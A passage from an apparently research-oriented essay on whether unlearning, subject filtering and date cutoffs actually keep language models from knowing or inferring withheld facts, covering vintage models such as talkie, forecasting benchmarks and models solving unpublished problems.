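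A benchmark that uses only chains can therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is. But a model needs the unlearned fact as a step towards answering Qian and colleagues' questions, so a correct answer mainly shows that the model never lost it. Someone who had filtered the training data would worry that the model could rebuild the fact from others, which these questions do not show.

### Finding the cheapest cut

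In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the choice of which supporting facts to remove. They used facts from the Harry Potter books, which language models have usually learned well. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer this if it retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

Their method first searches for paths of connected facts that lead from one end of the target to the other, here from Ron to Ginny. It prompts the model for facts about each person along the way, and also searches the model's internal representations for names missing from its answers. Another language model then discards paths that don't support the target. Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, and a standard calculation called a minimum cut selects the set of facts with the lowest total weight that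 breaks every remaining path. The method therefore tends to keep the facts the model is most confident about.

Wang and colleagues chose the 100 targets with the most supporting paths. In Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, the search found 2,618 valid paths, or about 26 per target. Removing the targets and all their supporting facts would have required removing 616 facts. The minimum cut reduced this to 236, made up of the 100 targets and 136 supporting facts. Removing so few supporting facts was enough to break all the paths because many of them shared premises.

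Removing the smaller list also did less damage. Using gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma 4 31B reduced its scores on neighbouring facts and general reasoning to zero. After the minimum cut was removed instead, the model gave the same answers as before to about 90% of questions about neighbouring facts, and its reasoning score fell only from 0.81 to 0.70. However, it forgot less thoroughly. On a scale where 1 means that every supporting path is broken, removing the minimum cut scored 0.69, while removing only the targets scored 0.55.

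The method also worked less well on longer lists of targets. The score, averaged over five unlearning methods in Qwen, was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search missed more of the paths to the additional targets. Even with 100 targets, the search found no valid path for four, although the books supplied at least one for each.

A developer could adapt this to filtering by running the search on an unfiltered model, then deleting every statement of the selected facts from the training data and training a new model. This would avoid the side effects of gradient ascent, but the new model could still use any chain of inference that the search missed.

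### From family trees to science

The minimum cut was small partly because family relationships form clear paths that share many facts. Scientific evidence more often accumulates, with each result making a conclusion somewhat more probable. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible answers, a filter would have to remove three of five clues, or 48 of 50, to lower the probability of the right answer to 9%.

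A stricter standard is even harder to meet. According to *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), a method has fully removed the answer to a question only if a different answer would not have led to predictably different weights. In symbols, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer Y must be zero:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. For filtering, meeting this standard would generally require the remaining text not to depend on the answer. That is easy for a random code but close to impossible for a law of nature, because a different law would change countless measurements in the retain domain. A model that met the standard could still make an educated guess. For example, anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out that it was founded a million years ago.

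Clues do share one kind of premise, the theory needed to interpret them. Removing that theory might make dozens of measurements useless as evidence, but chemists and doctors probably use it every day. The smallest set of deletions may therefore do the most harm to legitimate work. Wang and colleagues penalized the removal of a fact according to the model's confidence in it, but a developer filtering scientific text would have to estimate how much legitimate work depends on each premise.

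Nobody could write out the rules of inference for such a subject either. Wu and colleagues needed 48 rules just for family relationships. A judge like the one Wei and colleagues used would not need such a list, but it would have to know enough science to recognise which harmless results can be combined into a dangerous one.

The developer may want to remove a capability rather than a particular fact. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge of specific facts from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes across several fields. For example, a model might reconstruct a way of attacking software from basic programming concepts, which no developer would remove from a model meant to write code. Removing knowledge of security flaws could also leave a model unable to recognise and avoid them in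 its own code. The paper argues this without testing it experimentally, but the argument fits the opinion of Anthropic's Jerry Wei that a sufficient filter would probably have to remove much of biology and chemistry.

A narrow filter is most likely to work when every derivation depends on the same specialised result, such as a measurement with no other use. Deleting the reports of that measurement would then block all the derivations with little harm to legitimate science. The settings found by trial and error in some technical procedures may be results of this kind.

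A filter can also succeed while leaving some derivations intact, if the model can't follow them. This may partly explain why the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained kept their general biology knowledge but still did badly on questions about the removed subject. Wei and colleagues considered only chains of up to three facts, a reasonable limit for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A more capable model can follow longer chains and make better use of weak evidence, so the developer has to remove more to withhold the same fact from it.

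## Does a date cutoff keep a model from knowing what happened next?

A developer who withholds a subject has to decide how much supporting knowledge to remove with it. A date cutoff avoids that decision by removing later text on every subject. A model trained only on text from before 1931 should be able to predict no more about the Second World War than a very well-read person could have in 1930. In practice, later text gets into the training data labeled with earlier dates, and some later events can be predicted from earlier text.

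### New pages in old books

Talkie is the largest vintage model that its makers know of. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say it has 13 billion parameters and that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American copyright on earlier works has expired.

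Vintage models have been called "contamination-free by construction", meaning that they can't have seen the tests researchers give them. That claim is fairly safe for tests of modern programming, since Python didn't exist in 1930, but it is less safe for history. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie, a vintage model with a 1930 cutoff, named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws, two of them with the wrong year. It can also give some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany.

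Talkie must have read about Roosevelt's laws, because their names are close to arbitrary and nobody could have inferred them. A shrewd observer in 1930 might, however, have predicted that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president.

Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering. A library catalogue may give a modern document the wrong date. An old book may also come in a newer edition, with an introduction or footnotes added decades later. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in a 1960 edition.

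Journals cause a subtler problem, because a library's main date for a series can be the year it began. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. The model nonetheless gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to long-running series that had started before the cutoff. Their filter had let through volumes from decades later.

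Modern facts can also enter the training data through transcription. Every text from 1930 exists on paper, so software has to turn scanned pages into text. Conventional software makes so many mistakes that, for the same amount of compute, a model trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Newer transcription software, built on modern AI models, makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it inserts modern facts, probably because it reads smudged lines partly by guessing from its modern training data. Levine and colleagues are developing a "vintage" transcription system instead.

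Fine-tuning can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to chat using examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but in later stages they used Anthropic's Claude to grade its answers and converse with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing the answers in their fine-tuning data to use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of ordinary function words.

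Searching for modern words doesn't reliably find text written after a cutoff date. Kocur (2026) describes this problem in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. "Stalin" was already a surname in the press of 1914. A text from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan would run until then, and a scanning error turned 1289 into 1989. The search also misses modern books that happen to avoid modern words. Kocur checked the origins of almost 4,000 documents and found 13 scans from a lending collection that holds modern editions, as well as 27 uploads with no statement of rights. None of them had a recorded publication date that suggested a problem.

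Even after these checks, Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection is later text from one of its two sources. That is roughly 3 to 26 million of its 6.7 billion tokens, though much of this text is translated literature that probably contains little about later events.

Small leaks may matter more as models grow. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and his laws, while the 13-billion-parameter version had also learned about the war. The two versions may have differed in ways other than size, but Rathi and Radford had already suggested that small leaks through data filters in general might matter more in larger models.

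### What a clean test result is worth

Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. Each question described an event without giving the year. By the strict standard, a correct answer had to contain the right year and some accurate information that was not in the question. The lenient standard dropped the year. These are the results for the fine-tuned versions of the two largest models:

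| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (1930) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

This test can detect a leak only if the model remembers what it read. By the strict standard, TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of events before the cutoff. It would presumably have recalled about 6% of later events too if its training data had covered them equally well, so the 0.1% it recalled after the cutoff is better compared with 6% than with 100%. By the lenient standard, the rate after the cutoff was 3% of the rate before it for TypewriterLM and just under 2% for talkie. Both figures are still low, and some of the lenient passes may be sensible guesses from the description.

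The zero result for talkie is more troubling, because its makers had already shown with one well-chosen question that it knew about Roosevelt. The test covered 1,025 later events and still did not detect this leakage.

That is a reason for caution about the cleanest result so far, which comes from ChronoGPT, a family of small models with a separate cutoff for every year from 1999 to 2024. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested the models on six presidential elections. For each election, they gave every model a list of three successive presidents, with the years they took office, and had it fill in the next name. They also had the models complete six sentences about major events, such as the financial crisis of 2008 and the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022.

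No model correctly named a president or event from after its cutoff. For the period before their cutoffs, the models got 67 of 83 answers right on presidents and 76 of 80 on events. Most models from before the pandemic completed a sentence about 2020 with "Asian flu" or "Spanish flu".

ChronoGPT probably contains less information from after its cutoff than talkie does. Its data come largely from web snapshots, archived news and scientific papers that carry a publication date, although He and colleagues acknowledge that scanned documents may carry the wrong date. But a test of twelve questions can't show much, especially when it counts only a model's most probable answer. The models also recalled earlier events unreliably. Every model with a cutoff from 2015 onwards named George W. Bush, not Barack Obama, as the winner of the 2008 election, so their failure to name later presidents is only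 modest evidence that the training data never mentioned those presidents.

A correct answer isn't proof of leakage either. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether the American economy grew at an annual rate above or below 2% in that quarter. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, and 0.64 when the test also included earlier quarters.

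A model can score well without foresight if it happens to lean towards "above" for dates when growth was strong. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared ordinary models with models that could not have been trained on the answers, rather than with 0.5. For one comparison, they tested each quarter using the ChronoGPT model whose training had ended before that quarter, and this scored 0.48. Six of seven ordinary open-weight models did clearly better, so they had probably learned from their training data which years had strong growth.

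### A different cutoff for every subject

A single date rarely describes what a model knows. Cheng, Marone and colleagues, whose research Ai2 describes, collected successive versions of the same documents and measured how well models predicted each one. If a model predicts the versions up to 2021 well but later ones increasingly badly, its knowledge of that subject effectively ends in 2021, even if some of its training data comes from 2023.

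One cause is that recent web crawls contain old pages. Another is that software for removing near-duplicates may keep an old version of a page and discard the current one. Both affect some subjects more than others, depending on how often people revise the pages and how many copies exist.

Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's training data, which is open to anyone, for exact passages from the statements and minutes of the committee that sets American interest rates. The latest passages they found dated from November 2, 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. The training data may still include later news reports about the committee's decisions.

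The last months before a cutoff are also thinly covered because people keep writing about events for years. A model whose data ends in June may therefore know a lot about last year's election but little about what happened in May. Researchers still can't test foresight with an event from just before the stated cutoff, because the model may have read about that event even if it knows little else about that month.

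### Measuring surprise at later events

If a cutoff holds, the model's expectations about later events are real forecasts. One way to examine them is to measure how improbable the model finds a description of something that happened later. Researchers call this surprise, and it is simply loss expressed in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) ÷ number of bytes in the text

In plain English text, a byte is one character. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets us compare models that split words differently. Suppose a model gives a 100-character description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰. That is 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. Small differences on this scale are large differences in probability. At 1.3 bits per byte, the same description would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times less probable.

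Levine and colleagues measured talkie's error in predicting the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", and averaged the results by decade. The error rose after the cutoff, particularly for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Vintage models with different cutoffs all showed higher surprise for events after their cutoff, while Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary modern model, showed no such rise. But the rise began slightly before the cutoffs, which ignorance of the future can't explain. This early rise may reflect how little had been written by then about the most recent years.

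Unfamiliar words probably explain part of the later rise. A model trained on text up to 1930 might give some probability to people reaching space one day, but it would still give a headline about a "cosmonaut" a very low probability because the word wasn't in its training data. Kocur measured this effect by placing older and newer words in matching Polish sentences. For the largest of Kocur's models, words from after 1918 took about 3.1 bits per byte more to encode than older words. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. At that rate, one new nine-letter word adds about 28 bits, or 0.28 bits per byte over a 100-character description, regardless of how probable the event itself was under the model.

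The general style of the language may matter less for talkie. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from a test of everyday common sense in nineteenth-century prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while talkie's rose from 51.2% to 52.3%, a change small enough to be chance. But even if a model handles modern sentences well, its training text still lacks "television" as a household object and the names of countries that didn't exist when the text was written.

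The rise in the 1950s and 1960s could therefore mean that the world had become harder to foresee from 1930, or that the descriptions had filled up with new words. The levelling off is equally ambiguous. Perhaps talkie's knowledge was of no further use beyond a certain point, or perhaps later descriptions mostly reused the postwar vocabulary. To separate these, researchers could pair each true event with a false one in almost the same words, such as the same election with the other candidate winning:

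preference for the true event = log₂ [P(true description) ÷ P(false description)]

Both descriptions contain the new words, so most of the effect of those words cancels out. A positive average over many pairs would be evidence of foresight, as long as nothing had leaked.

*The Archive is Not a Toy*, a critique on the historians' website Active History, complains that the talkie announcement makes confident claims about prediction without giving researchers enough to reproduce the experiment. The point about reproduction is fair, but Levine and colleagues do call the experiment an early attempt. They plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens with distance from the cutoff.

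Talkie's developers need larger models for that. In April 2026 they were training a GPT-3-level model, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated that over a trillion tokens of historical text would eventually support a model like the original ChatGPT. No larger talkie seems to have appeared by early December.

Models with more recent cutoffs have far more text to learn from. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of dated web text. On standard tests, they came within a few percentage points of leading open-weight models trained without a cutoff. Talkie lagged further behind a model with the same design and training compute that was trained on modern text. Removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge.

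### Elections, trends and shocks

How much a perfect reasoner could foresee depends on the event. Scheduled events are the easiest. A model with a 1930 cutoff can talk sensibly about the 1936 presidential campaign without having read anything from that year, so asking it whether the election took place would not show whether later text had leaked into its training data.

A forecast based on a trend gets less accurate further into the future. Suppose a country's population grows steadily, apart from independent yearly errors that are typically 0.5%. After n years, the typical error is about 0.5% × √n, which is 1% after four years and 5% after a hundred. The real error would probably be larger, since the trend can change. A date cutoff therefore does very little to keep a model from estimating the next year's population, but somewhat more to keep it from estimating the population a century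 later.

Shocks such as pandemics, assassinations and financial crashes are hard to date but not always hard to imagine. Take a kind of disaster with a 3% chance of happening in any given year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one within n years is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

A 3% annual chance amounts to 26% over ten years and 78% over fifty. A model could therefore be fairly confident that such a disaster would happen within fifty years of its cutoff, while giving each year only a 3% chance. If it then names the right year, leakage is a more likely explanation than foresight. ChronoGPT's guesses of "Asian flu" and "Spanish flu" show the same limit, since past pandemics can suggest that another will come but not what people will call it.

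### Current models against expert forecasters

The vintage models are weak, so their forecasts reveal little about what a leading model could infer. The best current evidence comes from tournaments in which AI systems and people forecast events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have seen the outcomes.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It uses the Brier score, the average of

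(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04 on that question, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Early in 2026, superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 points, about as much as the models had gained in a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute expected models to draw level in November, but they did so sooner. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI.

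In May, AI systems matched superforecasters on questions about trends, such as how a published economic series will change. Computers are well suited to looking up how often such changes have happened before. By July, Cassi's system had also overtaken the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute must use statistics to estimate how those forecasters would have done on newer questions, and it agrees that this becomes less reliable with time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that entrants receive the current market price with each market question. The paper reports that 442 entrants did worse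 than that price, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching experts on these questions is less impressive if copying the price does about as well.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, makes a more direct comparison by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 tournament scored 297 questions and attracted 173 bots. In the next round, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

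Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. He thinks it is much less clear how well AI does on other kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.

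The leading forecasting systems search for recent news, which a model limited to its weights can't do. Cassi's system, for instance, writes its own search queries and keeps the relevant, up-to-date results before it makes a forecast. Most of the questions also concern the near future, so expert-level accuracy on them doesn't mean that a model could predict events five years after its cutoff without a search tool. But the results do show that a model's skill at drawing conclusions from evidence is no longer an obvious obstacle. If a leading model fails to foresee something that a cutoff removed, the more likely reason is that the remaining text didn't contain enough information to predict it.

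Backtests on models without later knowledge give a rough idea of how much apparent predictive skill remains when a model can't recall the outcomes. In one such test, He and colleagues had models label news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated trading on the labels from 2007 to 2023. They compared the results by Sharpe ratio, which measures average return relative to how much returns vary. ChronoGPT scored 0.95 when each year's test used only versions trained on earlier data. Two larger models whose training data extended beyond some or all of the period scored 1.53 and 1.76.

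Dividing 0.95 by 1.76 gives 54%, which He and colleagues treat as the minimum that remains without leakage. Some of the larger models' lead may come from better language ability. The test also gave models the day's headlines, so it measured how well they interpret new evidence rather than what they could have predicted at their cutoff.

### Working out today's date

A model can also estimate the present date from its training data. That date always falls after the cutoff, so no document can give it directly, but documents about earlier models can show how long developers usually take to release a model and how long people keep using it.

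Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out about two months after its June 2026 cutoff, so its training data could not have included its release date. But if it knew its cutoff and had learned from earlier models to expect a delay of this length, it could infer that the current date was probably September 2026 or later.

Retirement dates vary more. Anthropic's list of training cutoffs includes both Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, and Claude Opus 4.7, with data up to January 2026, so Opus 3 was still listed at least 29 months after its cutoff. The same page lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, with data up to July 2025, as retiring soon. These two cases don't establish a usual lifetime, so the table covers several made-up patterns of use for a model released on September 1, 2026. The probability of each date is proportional to how much people use the model that day.

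| Pattern of use after release | Chance that it is still 2026 | Middle estimate of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Even for 12 months | 33% | start of March 2027 |
| Falls steadily to zero over 12 months | 56% | mid-December 2026 |
| Even for 24 months | 17% | start of September 2027 |

In the first case, only four of the twelve months of use fall in 2026, so a model asked for the current year should answer 2027, even though it has read nothing from that year. In the second case, 2026 is slightly more likely, because people use the model most in its first few months. In all three cases, the worst answer is that it is still June 2026, which is the answer that comes most easily from the training data.

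The estimated date depends on the model's estimate of its cutoff. If the model infers its cutoff from how much it can recall about each month, it will probably guess too early, because its training data contains less about the last few months. A three-month error in the cutoff shifts the estimated date by three months. The prompt may correct the error, for instance if a user mentions a product the model doesn't recognize. Many chat products include the date in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to estimate it.

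## Can a model rediscover what its data left out?

A model needs only a few facts and some arithmetic to work out today's date from its training cutoff. A scientific discovery usually takes much longer reasoning, including many ideas that fail. The model would do most of that reasoning while answering, and a data filter can limit only the premises it starts from. To study how far models can get, some researchers train them on old text and check whether they reach later discoveries. Others give the best current models problems whose answers nobody has published.

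### General relativity from a 1911 library

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested at a summit in New Delhi that developers train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

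Some of the hardest thinking behind general relativity was already in print by 1911. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) traces Einstein's route to the theory. He published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity. He didn't see until 1912 that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which geometers had developed in the previous century. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close to the right equations, but they rejected them because of a mistake about how the equations behave when gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to recover from that mistake.

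The 1911 library also contained a way to check the answer. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's equations gave the right figure. A falling apple could not have provided this check because it looks the same under both theories.

Even so, astronomers could explain Mercury's orbit without a new theory, by supposing that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. Newton's theory with a suitable Vulcan predicts the orbit as well as general relativity does, so the orbit alone gives little reason to favor either theory. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a similar case. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Many physicists continued to believe in the ether and looked for reasons its effects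 were hidden. Hendrik Lorentz, for example, proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to cancel the expected signal.

A group of academics, mostly computer scientists, has proposed a more general procedure called the Einstein Test. A committee chooses a past breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The testers tell the AI system which problems puzzled scientists at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. The system can then ask for experimental results, and experts supply any that scientists of the period could have obtained. If it needs a result that the techniques of the time couldn't produce, it can design an experiment for the experts to carry out. It passes if its solution is equivalent to or better than the historical one.

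Hassabis's test measures what a system can conclude from existing knowledge, while the Einstein Test also lets it collect new evidence. A user with a laboratory could let a filtered model collect new evidence too.

### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried a similar test with Machina Mirabilis, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1900. As Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Hla wanted to see whether the model could come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. His test is harder than Hassabis's because the model had never read about special relativity.

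Hla described physical observations to the model, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light of the same colour releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, whereas bluer light does. This is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave, but easy if light arrives in packets, as Einstein proposed in 1905. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea.

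It is hard to know how much of this the model worked out itself. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and many books from before 1900 discuss his theory, so the model may have been adapting an old idea. People who already know the right answer are also likely to notice the one reply that resembles it.

Most of the model's other attempts failed. Zhang reports that it could produce plausible language about physics but mostly imitated old texts, without understanding how the phenomena were related. Hla also concluded that the model was matching plausible text and had no real insight.

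The model failed even after Hla gave it the thought experiment behind general relativity, in which a physicist in an accelerating lift can't tell the acceleration from gravity. This points to weak reasoning at least as much as to missing information.

### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues tested whether their vintage models could program in Python, which no writer before 1931 could have explained. The problems came from HumanEval, a standard programming test. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. They gave the models 100 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one worked.

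This scoring is generous. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If a model gets credit when at least one of 100 attempts is correct, a model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting credit, and one that is right 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance. The measure still suits programming, because a user can run all 100 programs and keep the one that works.

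The vintage models still did far worse than models of the same design trained on modern web text, which includes a lot of code. The vintage models' scores improved slowly but steadily with size. Every correct answer they gave was either a simple one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, and did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It might, but the model had 100 attempts, and swapping a plus for a minus is one of the simplest changes it could try.

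Some later text had slipped into talkie's training data, but the programs would probably have been better if that text had included much Python. The models most likely learned what they needed from the examples in the prompt, much as filtered models can use dangerous knowledge that someone supplies. Their training had given them some arithmetic and an ability to adapt patterns, which a subject filter would normally leave intact.

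### Too small to be a fair test

We can't infer much from these weak results about what a leading model could rediscover. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 230 times as many parameters as talkie and 900 times as many as Hla's model. Developers also train leading models with reinforcement learning to reason at length, try different approaches and check their work.

There isn't enough old text to train a vintage model of that size well. Even the larger collection that Levine and colleagues plan would support only something like the original ChatGPT. It might be possible to train the model further without giving away later discoveries, for example on logic puzzles or mathematics known at the time. Until someone builds a strong enough vintage model, a failed rediscovery could mean either that the old text lacked the necessary evidence or that the model was too weak to use it.

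A success would be more informative than a failure, because if a small model trained on badly transcribed newspapers could infer a later discovery, a stronger model with the same evidence probably could too.

Vintage models also have less knowledge to draw on than a modern model whose training data was filtered by subject. Hla's model lacked twentieth-century mathematics, computing and chemistry, as well as the physics Hla wanted it to discover.

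### Proofs that nobody had written

Testing models on open problems avoids the difficulty of filtering old text. If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't have leaked into the training data, so researchers can use the most capable models available.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It implies that the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate by not much more than √x. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved it. A computer checked all of the proof's roughly 17 million lines, according to Guokr's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026).

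A month earlier, an internal Anthropic model had refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Well-known methods take about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), who simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, give a method with an exponent of 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, and ignoring constant factors, the saving is

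(10⁹)^(2 − 1.9992) = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.02

or about 2%. This has little practical value, but it proves that a standard assumption was false.

Neither proof was in any training data, but that did not prevent a model from finding it. For 3SUM, the training text may even have been misleading, because computer scientists had based other results on the hypothesis for years. A model that only repeated the prevailing view would have had no reason to look for a faster method.

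*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that language models face formal limits set by their training distribution and the dates of their data, and that they fail to generate scientific data beyond those limits. This doesn't fit the 2026 proofs as a general claim about new knowledge, but it is more convincing for measurements. If no theory predicts an instrument's reading, a model can't work it out through more reasoning.

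The proofs are only indirect evidence about filtering. The models could draw on all of published mathematics, and a filter that excluded number theory would have removed much of what the Riemann proof needed. Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The successes also don't establish a success rate, because failed attempts on other problems get much less attention.

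But recovering a withheld fact may be easier than solving a famous open problem, because someone has already found the fact, often decades ago and without a computer. The person asking for it also knows that an answer exists and may know roughly what it does, while mathematicians working on an open conjecture don't know whether it is true.

### Forty-nine out of fifty

A recent physics test provides a success rate. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, asked a leading model to solve a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he expected. Raju and a colleague then collected similar problems from other physicists, who had to either give up publishing their results elsewhere or do a small research project for the test. Each problem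 would take a leading expert about a day.

The physicists had in effect perfectly withheld the answers to these 50 problems by never publishing them. In September, leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. By the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%.

Astra's replies also included claims that some of its supposedly wrong answers were right. Chang (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, reports that the experts rechecked their calculations and repeatedly found small mistakes. Raju and his colleague, Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind, finally gave Astra 49 out of 50. If they rechecked only the answers on which Astra and the experts disagreed, they could have missed cases in which both were wrong, though it would take many such cases to change the overall result.

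This is the best evidence so far that a model can reach specific, unpublished scientific results by reasoning. Each problem had a definite answer that an expert could calculate from known physics. The answers therefore resemble withheld facts that could be worked out from the remaining text, but not facts that depend on a missing experiment. Astra had also read the physics related to each problem, some of which a filter might remove.

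Researchers interviewed in Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* say AI systems still lack the taste to choose which questions are worth asking. That is a serious weakness in a scientist, but it matters less for recovering withheld knowledge, because the user can choose the question.

### Does discovery need a leap?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model is "structurally incapable" of the leap that produces new scientific premises. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when someone predicts that an apple will fall because unsupported objects fall. Induction finds the rule from many examples. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. He thinks AI has become good at deduction and induction.

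His argument about induction starts from the fact that training changes a model to reduce its prediction errors. Before general relativity, there were almost no errors to reduce. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal. To reduce the small remaining error in Mercury's orbit, a model would more likely have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan than rebuilt the theory of space and time.

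Deduction couldn't have supplied the new premises either, because it only draws consequences from existing ones. Zahavy thinks Einstein found them by imagining physical experience, such as what someone would feel in free fall or in an accelerating lift. A language model is trained on descriptions of falling but has no physical experience of it. Zahavy therefore proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and observe the results.

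Research by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues supports part of this argument. They gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model learned something from the data, but instead of finding Newton's law, it came up with a different wrong law of gravity for each system. Good predictions evidently don't guarantee that a model has found the underlying rule. But this was a specialised model of orbits, not a language model that could draw on physics texts in its training data and write out its reasoning.

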